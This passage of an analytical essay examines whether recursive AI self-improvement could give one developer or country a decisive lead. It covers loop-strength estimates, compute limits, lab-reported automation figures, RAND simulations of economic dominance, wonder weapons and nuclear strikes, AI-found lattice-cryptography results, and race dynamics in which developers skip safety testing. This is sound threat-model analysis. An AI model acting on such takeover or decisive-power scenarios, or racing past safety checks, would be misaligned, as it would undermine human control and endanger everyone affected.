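In the model's accelerating case, ten doublings of efficiency take 39 months, and efficiency becomes infinite at month 40. This example requires an r of about 2 if λ is 1. If each doubling instead took 1.3 times as long as the last, ten doublings would take 43 years.

If a follower goes through the same process exactly three months later and learns nothing from the leader, it stays three months behind, but the capability gap, measured here by efficiency, becomes much larger.

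| Months since the start | Leader's efficiency compared with the start | Leader's efficiency compared with the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1.15× |
| 20 | 3.8× | 1.3× |
| 30 | 15× | 1.7× |
| 35 | 57× | 2.5× |
| 39 | 1,300× | 15× |

The lead gives an advantage of about 15% at the start and about fifteenfold one month before the limit. Most of the increase comes in the last few months, so a company could be in such a loop for two years without its advantage looking unusual.

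The equation reaches infinite efficiency at month 40, which is impossible, so some assumption in the model must fail before then. One candidate is the assumption that doublings can keep getting faster, since each new model takes time to build and test. By month 30 the next doubling would take less than three months, and a few doublings later each would take less than one. If no doubling could take less than three months, a three-month lead would never amount to more than a factor of two in efficiency. The real minimum may be shorter, because developers can improve the software around a model faster than they can train a new one.

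Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a limit of this type. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for diseases. It compares how strongly an improvement helps further research with how quickly that research is getting harder. When this number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next. But if the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, those effects can at most double every six months, however many researchers the company adds. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle.

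### Do AI researchers run out of chips?

The main objection to the loop is that research needs experiments, and experiments need compute. A million AI researchers sharing one small cluster would spend most of their time waiting for results. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well good thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is 2, a company responds to a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute by using 2% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute can largely replace each other when the elasticity is above 1, but below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project. The table shows what happens in the type of model Whitfill and Wu use if a company gets 100 times as many researchers with no extra compute, assuming that it starts with equal amounts of both and that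 the model gives them equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain in useful research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 2.58 | 35× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double research effort. The loop could then accelerate indefinitely only if new ideas got so much easier to find as the field advanced that a fixed human staff would also keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

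Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the wages, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. Using raw compute, the estimate is 2.58, because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers and the companies bought far more of it per person. But frontier models also grew, so an experiment close to full size became more expensive. When they count such experiments instead of raw compute, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

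The data are too weak to choose between these answers. There are only 27 yearly observations, the staff numbers include people who don't do research, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a later Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using a different constant ratio would not change the estimated elasticity, but it could change if the ratio varied over the years, and Whitfill and Wu warn that their second answer is especially vulnerable to this.

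Tom Davidson of Forethought gives several replies to the compute objection. Economists' low estimates of elasticity come mostly from ordinary industries and modest changes in inputs, so they may be a poor guide to researchers who think many times faster than people. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments at any given level of ability.

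The last reply works only if small experiments remain informative. If the developer keeps using its efficiency gains to build more capable models, and has to test ideas on models close to the latest one, it can run no more of those tests than before. The Chinchilla correction and the scale-dependent gains of the transformer suggest that some important ideas need large tests.

Compute therefore seems more likely to limit how far the loop goes than to prevent it from starting. Both sides already allow for some limit from compute. In *AI 2027*, 200,000 copies of an expert AI coder speed up algorithmic progress only about fourfold, partly because experiments slow them down. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated in 2025 that a software-driven explosion would probably fit at least three years of AI progress into one, but probably not ten. A laboratory could settle much of the argument by giving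 randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and comparing their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this experiment but says it would be expensive, and suggests the cheaper option of asking research managers how extra researchers or compute would affect progress.

### What the laboratories report

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also cites Anthropic's figures that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, and that staff estimated Claude Mythos Preview made them roughly four times as productive. These figures measure different things. A program can have twice as many lines without being any better, and the fourfold figure comes from a survey of employees' opinions about their own company's tool.

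Research decisions are closer to what the loop needs. In Anthropic's published tests, Mythos Preview made a better choice than the company's human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than finding a new one, because someone has already shown that the answer exists.

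In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude directed the work while people supervised it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure does not measure Claude's share of discoveries or how much faster research went.

The effect on overall progress has looked smaller. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress. There may now be evidence of one. The website Globaia says that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 with internal data, scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. Globaia puts the pace of progress at about double. But the figure is second-hand and concerns well-specified tasks, on which AI-assisted research should show results first, so it doesn't establish that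 Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at everything.

OpenAI said on 6 September that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and heavy users used more than $7,000.

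The same report shows that much of the work still depended on people. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had much more compute than before, so agents may not account for most of the increase. OpenAI expects the speedup in research to be smaller than the increase in these measures of activity.

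Outsiders disagree more about what the companies' published figures imply than about the figures themselves. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told Lambert (2026), in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, that they are not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck that researchers' spending on OpenAI's coding agent was doubling every month, though he thought some of the growth could come from staff switching from ChatGPT. He also saw no sign that the companies had an alarming private result that would explain their recent warnings.

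### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The economist Tom Cunningham, who works at METR, and eight colleagues tried to answer this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their test multiplies three quantities:

loop strength = returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency

The index is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of these quantities exceeds 1. The calculation uses 1 for the returns to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. The last quantity, the number of index points added when efficiency grows 2.72-fold, is about 6.5, so a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 points.

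On these figures, each extra point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If AI barely helped engineers then and later made them four times as productive, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. That gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half of what is needed.

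Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation, and different assumptions can easily raise or lower the result. A separate METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would give at most about 4% per point. Making engineers more productive also doesn't increase the compute available for research. If researchers account for a third of the cost, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

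But if all algorithmic progress runs at tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research inputs still grow threefold, the returns to research are about 2.1. The threshold then falls to 7% per point, below the disputed 9%. However, research inputs have probably grown faster than threefold recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. That would push the threshold back up.

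The estimate is also an average over more than a year in which the tools improved greatly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. So an estimate below the threshold in 2026 is weak evidence that it will still be below the threshold in 2028. In August 2025, before most of these figures existed, the median expert in a METR forecasting study gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%.

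### From more code to better AI

There are good reasons to expect a large gain in coding to become a smaller gain in research. If coding takes up 40% of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project as a whole goes only 1.56 times as fast:

1 / (0.6 + 0.4 / 10) = 1.56

Even instant coding would give an overall speedup of only 1.67 times. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

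Studies of ordinary software show similar losses. In a randomised trial run by METR in early 2025 (Becker et al.), experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. Today's agents are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reported gains. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He et al., 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor with similar projects that didn't. Adopters produced much more code at first, but the increase soon faded. Their code stayed more complex and set off more automated quality warnings, and the extra complexity seems to have slowed later work.

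The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (reported in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). If AI research followed the same pattern, a company that nearly tripled its coding would complete about 30% more projects, and not all of those would improve its models.

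AI research differs from ordinary software development because a developer can often check automatically whether a change makes training cheaper, without having to attract users. Such checks suit AI agents well, but also steer them towards improvements that are easy to measure. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose that training requires two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and further work on the cheaper process can save at most another $500,000. Progress then stalls until AI gets better at improving the other process too.

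*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same difficulty with research tasks that depend on one another. In this model, better algorithms let each chip do more AI research and reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect matters more as AI labour becomes plentiful, because more AI workers cannot make up for a missing human judgement. The model leaves out shortages of compute, which would slow the loop further.

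Burtsev's reproduction number also accounts for losses between an idea and a finished model. Suppose the number would be 3 if a company could use every improvement its AI suggests. If only a quarter of the potential gain survives review, testing and training, the number is 0.75, and the loop fades. Faster review alone could then push the number over the threshold, so two companies with equally good models could end up on opposite sides of it.

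### Using a model before anyone else

A developer can use its newest model for months before rivals see it. Two days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the company's coding product Codex, wrote that the model had probably been "our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". In the same post, reproduced in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026), he said that productivity had jumped so much that his team moved some plans from mid-2027 to OpenAI's developer conference in 2026.

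This is direct testimony from someone who used the model, but he was also promoting a product OpenAI had just started selling. He wrote about product plans, and bringing some of them forward by about six months does not put OpenAI's research six months further ahead. He also had no comparison with what the team would have done using the best public model.

Still, on 8 September, five days after Astra's release began, OpenAI credited an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" with a claimed solution to a famous mathematical problem. Liberty concludes that by the time competitors can use one generation, the leader may already be working with the next. Whether this lead lasts depends on whether the leader's private advantage grows faster than it spreads to competitors.

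Secret use also costs the developer revenue. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second feedback loop, in which better AI brings in money that buys the compute for still better AI. A company that hides its models weakens that loop. Short delays before release avoid most of this loss, and they are already normal because of safety testing.

### Rivals with the same loop

OpenAI and Anthropic both report large amounts of AI-assisted research, so neither is the only company with this loop. If their tools sped both up equally, the lead in months would not change, as in the earlier example, where it stays at three months while the capability gap grows. But small differences in speed matter more than the initial lead. Suppose a rival starts level with the leader but runs the same loop at 80% of its speed, perhaps because it has fewer chips. The rival reaches the model's limit after 50 months instead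 of 40. When the leader is one month from the limit, its efficiency is almost 70 times the rival's, compared with 15 times for a rival that is equally fast but three months behind.

Diffusion works against this, because a larger gap leaves the rival more to copy. Gan's model of a leader and a follower includes both effects. In his scenario, AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best scientists in every field, and research becomes ten times as productive along the way. The leader covers this distance in 18 months, but takes 15 of them to get halfway. The follower starts six months behind, which is about 6% of the distance. In the last six of those 18 months, the leader covers about 70% of the distance.

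Diffusion would keep the actual gap smaller than that, but the follower's own research is slow in this scenario, at about 13% of the leader's pace for the same ability on the same date. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months instead of 12 to catch up with a leader that stopped. These values are illustrative, but they show that the result depends heavily on how much of its own research the follower can do.

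Rivals can also buy the leader's tools. Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. Suppose that Anthropic's best internal model triples the speed of research and its best public model doubles it. In six months, Anthropic does the equivalent of 18 months of unaided research, a paying rival does 12, and a rival without either model does 6. Buying access therefore halves the leader's advantage, from 12 months of research to 6. The leader could refuse to sell, but the rival might then buy a similar model from another company.

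Sharing improvements between laboratories could even be what makes progress accelerate. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6, so improvements fade inside both. If each also passes improvements to the other with a strength of 0.5, the number for the pair is 1.1, and progress accelerates in both. Burtsev finds the same effect in simulated networks of three developers. In his open network, the first developer to go from a human-level threshold to a superhuman one takes 2.8 years. In a closed network with stronger loops inside each laboratory, it takes 6.1 years, and the gap between developers gradually widens. His numbers are only illustrative, but they show how AI research could accelerate sharply without giving any one company a lasting lead.

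If AI that improves AI runs out of new ideas, followers get another chance to catch up. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as developers near the limit of an approach, until the reproduction number falls below 1. The leader then slows down, and a follower using the same approach can reach nearly the same level a few months later. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use those months to hold its rivals back, or find a new approach first.

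A single breakthrough could revive a fading loop by raising the limit. With one set of Burtsev's illustrative values, a developer 80% of the way to the old limit has a reproduction number of about 0.6. A discovery that raised the limit by half would immediately lift that number to about 2.1, and the loop would accelerate again. If the discovery stayed secret, only one developer would get this second burst of progress, but an early leak could let rivals start the same burst soon afterwards.

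## Would a large lead in AI give decisive power?

A developer with a large lead in AI would still have to turn it into income, weapons or control over other states. In an economic model from RAND, a lead in AI could grow into lasting economic dominance, typically over ten years or more, if several strong assumptions hold. A quick military victory over a nuclear-armed rival looks much less likely. The closest real example so far of private AI research with strategic value is a group of encryption discoveries that became known in late 2026. As far as outsiders can tell, these discoveries haven't given their owners decisive power.

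### How a lead in AI could become a lead in income

Better AI adds to a country's income only where people use it. Suppose country A has an AI that doubles the speed of any work it helps with, but companies there use it for only 20% of their work. Country B's weaker AI makes work 1.5 times as fast, and companies there use it for 60%. A's output rises by 11% and B's by 25%.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report by Sytsma (2026), examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any work a person can, would last and when it would fade. Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which the income gap between leader and follower keeps widening by itself, until nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time to matter. The advantage is an ability to dominate, whether or not the leader wants to use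 it.

His model has two economies, a leader and a follower. Each makes a single good using capital, human workers and AGI, which can replace any worker. The model tracks the gaps between the two economies in AI quality, how widely they use AI, the hardware they have to run it and, in some versions, capital. A lead can grow in three ways.

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.
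- In a deployment flywheel, wide use of AI produces data and experience that improve it, which encourages wider use.
- With a hardware moat, income from AI pays for data centres faster than the follower can build its own.

An advantage in hardware can protect the leader even if the follower copies every new method. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched an American reasoning model with R1, but this did not give China more chips.

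Feedback between two gaps can keep both of them growing even if each would close on its own. A simplified version of the flywheel shows how:

yearly change in quality gap = f × usage gap − c × quality gap

yearly change in usage gap = g × quality gap − h × usage gap

Here c and h are the rates at which the quality and usage gaps would close if neither affected the other, and f and g are the strengths of the feedback between them. In the long run, both gaps grow if f × g is larger than c × h. Suppose the quality gap would close by 10% a year and the usage gap by 20%, so that c × h is 0.02. If f is 0.1 and g is 0.3, then f × g is 0.03, and both gaps eventually grow by about 3% a year. If faster copying raises c to 16%, then c × h is 0.032, and both gaps slowly shrink. Sytsma's full model has more variables but similar thresholds, so modest differences in diffusion can determine whether a lead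 lasts.

Sytsma examines four cases, in which investment responds either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity and a hardware shortage either limits the use of AI or doesn't. Quick investment favours the leader because capital flows to the more productive economy at once, while slow investment gives the follower time to catch up. A hardware shortage holds the leader back at first but can protect its lead later if its higher income lets it expand faster. The gap can keep widening in all four cases.

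### What RAND's simulations found

Nobody knows how strong these effects are, so Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 combinations of values drawn from wide ranges. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he reports that in 40–60% of the simulations, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. The percentage depended on how long the initial lead lasted and how quickly investment responded.

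| Cause of the 100-fold gap | Share of these cases | Median time to reach it | Cases avoided by acting at a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion, alone or with other mechanisms | 96% | about 10 years | 12% |
| Flywheel or hardware moat only | 4% (82 simulations) | about 14.5 years | over 90% |

The last column describes a policy Sytsma calls "full stack denial", in which the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its ability to expand. A real follower might try this by withholding materials that the leader's chip factories need. Sytsma also tested "ecosystem containment", which limits the spread of the leader's technology and so weakens the flywheel. With both policies, weak action taken early worked better than strong action taken late. A follower that waits until the gap is obvious in its national income may be too late to stop an intelligence explosion.

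The 40–60% is a share of simulations, not the probability that a lead in AI will become decisive. It depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, and wider ranges for diffusion would have changed it. Almost all of the 100-fold gaps also involve AI research that speeds itself up. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the strength of that loop in 2026 at a little over half of what it would need to sustain itself. If the loop stays that weak, most of these cases disappear, though some might still diverge because of the hardware moat.

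The growth rates are also extreme. If two economies start level and one is 100 times as rich ten years later, its income has grown about 58% a year faster than its rival's. China grew by roughly 10% a year in its best decades. Growth of 58% might be possible if AGI could replace every worker and companies could build data centres, power stations and factories fast enough. For most of the report, Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace workers perfectly, though he also shows that a decisive advantage remains possible if it can't. He also assumes that the AGI works reliably and stays under control, and that the strengths of the various effects never change, though they might weaken as the easy uses of AI ran out.

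The two competitors in the model are whole economies, so its results don't transfer directly to a single company with a secret algorithm. That company would need customers throughout its home economy to use the AI, and it would usually also want to sell abroad, which would raise the follower's income. A country could also gain a decisive economic advantage without the best AI. Sytsma points to China's record of building infrastructure and putting technology to use on a large scale.

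A large income gap also doesn't by itself give control, and Sytsma says his model doesn't cover military or geopolitical power. America's economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, ten times the gap he uses as his threshold. The United States still can't dictate to North Korea, largely because North Korea has nuclear weapons and its survival is in China's interest.

### Could AI produce a wonder weapon?

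A country with a large lead in AI might use the AI to invent a weapon that defeats its rivals before they can respond, without waiting for its economy to grow. The political scientist Weisiger (2025) describes the usual candidates for such a "wonder-weapon" in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. They include a cyberattack that completely disarms the enemy, an AI that plans and fights too fast for people to keep up, and surveillance that reveals every enemy unit, including hidden nuclear weapons.

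The argument for taking this possibility seriously is that nobody can list in advance what a much more capable intelligence would invent. In 1935, few generals would have predicted a bomb that could destroy a city. A surprise attack also needs to work only once, so a lead of a few months might be enough.

Weisiger thinks such an advantage would be real but much smaller than people expect. His first reason is that intelligence has limits against an opponent who is trying to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and the defender can properly defend only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, even a very clever attacker will meet the strong defence half the time. Weisiger describes Germany's defeat of France in 1940, often called a stroke of genius, as a gamble. If French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have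 cut off and surrounded the German army.

This argument is strongest when both sides know the options and neither can see the other's choice. An AI that could read the defender's messages would know which option the defender had chosen, as the Allies sometimes knew German plans after they broke Enigma. It might also find a third route. Weisiger would probably reply that a new option is still a risk. He expects the first military AGI, like current AI, to have blind spots that a motivated enemy could find and exploit.

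Weisiger considers cyberwar the most plausible area for a large advantage, but doubts that it would leave an enemy defenceless. Important systems often have an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks, and attackers can't reliably cross one. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, did so around 2009, when it got into Iran's isolated uranium plant at Natanz and ruined roughly 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and carried on enriching uranium. Weisiger also notes that Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine and failed to disable the country. But he was writing in November 2025, five months before an AI first completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack, so the Russian example may be an outdated guide to what AI can do.

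### Nuclear weapons and the disarming strike

Weisiger's strongest argument is that a disarming nuclear strike has to be almost perfect, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single one that gets through could do intolerable damage. Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average three survive, and the chance that none does is only 5%. If missile defences then have a 90% chance of stopping each surviving weapon, the attacker still has a 26% chance of losing at least one city.

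The calculation changes if the weapons share a weakness. A cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders might disable all 300 at once. But the attacker couldn't rehearse on the real system, and the attack might disable none of them. Countries also prepare for losing contact with their own forces. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for its commander in case an attack has destroyed the government.

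Weisiger's argument depends partly on submarines and mobile launchers being hard to find, and better AI might eventually make them easy to find. A country planning to destroy them would also have to trust that its AI had found all of them. For now, he thinks rational leaders would almost never attempt such a strike. Even a reliable nuclear monopoly might gain a country less than people imagine, as the US monopoly did between 1945 and 1949.

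Most countries don't have nuclear weapons, so they would be more vulnerable. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and badly prepared ones, which was already large when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. A leader in AI might therefore be able to defeat many smaller states quickly but still be unable to attack Russia or China. That would be a lot of power, but well short of the world domination Bostrom describes. Governing the defeated states would also be a problem. Weisiger adds that people might resist more stubbornly if they suspected an AGI of writing the occupier's messages.

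### Factories and armies take time

Speed on the battlefield is of only limited help against another advanced army. In Ukraine, each side has countered the other's drones with jamming equipment and even simple nets. Any system that gives one side a clear advantage also becomes a priority target for the other. Weisiger therefore expects an army that relies on AI to need a constant supply of replacements, and how fast factories can make them limits what the AI can achieve.

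Military production can be slow to increase. The United States was making about 14,000 large artillery shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Three years later, with plenty of money and political support, it had reached only about 40,000. An AI could design a better drone in an afternoon, but someone would still have to make the motors, batteries and explosives. Robots and better-run factories might eventually shorten the delay, but they take time to build too.

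Armies also need time to learn how to use new weapons. In 1940 France and Britain had more tanks than Germany, and many of the French ones had thicker armour and better guns. But Germany had put its tanks into fast-moving divisions and given them radios, while France had spread many of its own among the infantry. A military that received a highly capable AI would have to test it, train people to work with it and decide which orders it could give, which would use up months of its lead.

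Production and adoption are smaller obstacles if the lead lasts for years. A country 100 times as rich as its rival could spend 100 times as much on weapons and would have time to reorganise its army. Weisiger's reply is stronger against the idea of a sudden victory than against a slow build-up of the kind Sytsma models. Nuclear deterrence would protect a poor country in either case, as it does North Korea.

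### Anthropic's discovery about encryption

A secret way to break codes avoids many of these obstacles because it needs neither factories nor a new type of army. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist attack by future quantum computers. An internal research version of Claude found the results, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

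The leading type of post-quantum encryption uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but extremely hard in hundreds. Many practical systems use "structured" lattices, whose repeating patterns make the encryption faster but also give an attacker something to exploit. One of Anthropic's papers describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two structured systems, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are American government standards for agreeing on secret keys and for signing data. The other papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

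Claude found the method by doing mathematics on ordinary chips, so this is another case of AI improving a quantum algorithm. Only the attack would need a quantum computer, and it would have to be far larger than any that exists.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford, independently assessed the results. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The number of quantum operations required would have at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). For comparison, the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

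Cryptographers still care about the result because the number of steps the new attack needs grows more slowly as the problem gets larger. As a made-up example, if an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 10¹⁰⁰ × n², the new attack is slower for every n below about 350 but enormously faster at 700. The lattice sizes used in practice are also far below the point at which the new lattice attack would become faster. CIRG expects other researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. Anthropic agreed that the result has no practical effect today but said it now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices.

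Word of the results leaked in a distorted form before they were published. Anthropic had shared them with several CIRG members on 16 November. Rumours spread for the next two weeks, including a false claim that AI had broken RSA, the public-key method that still protects much of the web. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms. A cautious rival could have learned from the rumours that there was a result to find, but would not have known where to look for it.

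### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December the NSA, which protects American government communications as well as spying on foreign ones, separately warned that "frontier SI companies" had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption already in use. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) The NSA told the operators and suppliers of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

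The same day, the NSA published a calmer statement with the White House's cyber office and CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". But the agencies expected criminals and foreign adversaries to get similar AI, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle then jointly urged organisations to upgrade as soon as possible.

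The government has therefore confirmed that more than one AI company reported something relevant and that officials took it seriously. It has not named the companies or the vulnerable systems. The NSA also didn't say whether the private reports went beyond the discoveries already made public (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

An unnamed American official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. But Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* links the warning to Anthropic's papers. The official's account fits the wording of the warning better, because Anthropic's attack threatens the new post-quantum standards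 in theory, while the NSA referred to systems in use and told everyone to move to those same standards.

In its technical guidance, the NSA tells operators of government systems to remove several encryption methods that were already unapproved, including some that protect websites, software and cryptocurrencies. It does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them. It also accepts larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a temporary measure for systems that can't upgrade yet. This suggests that the NSA doesn't think RSA has been completely broken, though it might not reveal such a break in a public document.

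### How much power did the discoveries give anyone?

Intelligence agencies, and perhaps thieves, would highly value a company's ability to secretly read data protected by widely used encryption. The companies that made these discoveries reported them to the American government instead. They gave up their exclusive knowledge, but they may have given the government an advantage, because foreign networks might use the same vulnerable methods. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA will exploit those vulnerabilities. The NSA's public warning makes exploiting them harder, because foreign governments can read it and upgrade too.

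The defence was also ready before the discoveries became known, so defenders could respond by speeding up an existing plan. The American standards body NIST had published its first post-quantum cryptography standards, designed to protect against quantum computers, in 2024. In March 2026 Google recommended completing the move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029, a year earlier than the usual target. In June President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up their move, and on 1 October the NSA announced new measures for national security systems.

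This was partly luck. If AI had found a practical attack on the new standards, no replacement would have been as well prepared. CIRG therefore wants more standards based on different kinds of mathematics, and recommends combining methods so that an attacker has to break more than one. It also wants organisations to build systems that let them switch types of encryption quickly.

A defence protects people only once they install it, and the official timetables are long. Trump's order gives American agencies until 2030 to upgrade how their most important systems agree on keys, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything. Britain also aims to finish by 2035. Some devices have encryption built into their hardware, so their owners will have to replace them. If the undisclosed discoveries led to a practical attack in 2027, an attacker could have years to use it against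 organisations that had not upgraded.

Spies can also copy encrypted messages now and read them later, and the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting them. Some data will be exposed if:

years the data must stay secret + years until the upgrade is complete > years until an attack works

Suppose an organisation needs five years to upgrade and its messages must stay secret for ten. If an attack becomes practical in 12 years, messages sent just before the upgrade will be readable for the last three of those ten years. The upgrade protects new messages but not copies of old ones that someone has already taken.

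The discoveries may not stay with the companies and the government either. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level RAND security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Level 3 is supposed to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop capable states. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately commented. A mathematical method may fit in a few pages, so it would be much easier to steal than a model's weights.

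Outsiders also don't know how long the companies held the discoveries before reporting them, what an attack would cost, or whether it would need a quantum computer. The NSA referred to "companies" in the plural, which could mean that two developers independently found the same weakness or that each found a different one. If they found the same one, that would be strong evidence that such secrets don't stay exclusive for long. No one has shown publicly whether a Chinese developer or a foreign intelligence agency has made the same discoveries, and either would have good reason to keep them secret.

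## How does belief in a decisive lead change the race?

Belief in a decisive lead can make AI development more dangerous even if no such lead is possible. A developer that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to skip safety tests that take time, which gives its rivals a reason to skip them too. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would get one first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager recall in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. During the project, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. The calculations showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues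 stayed worried until after the first test.

### A race that trades safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each developer has some ability to build AI, which the model draws at random between 0 and μ. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The developer with the highest score wins:

score = ability − safety

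The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the resulting disaster ruins everyone. Each developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is hostility. If h is 0, the developer doesn't care who wins, and if h is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

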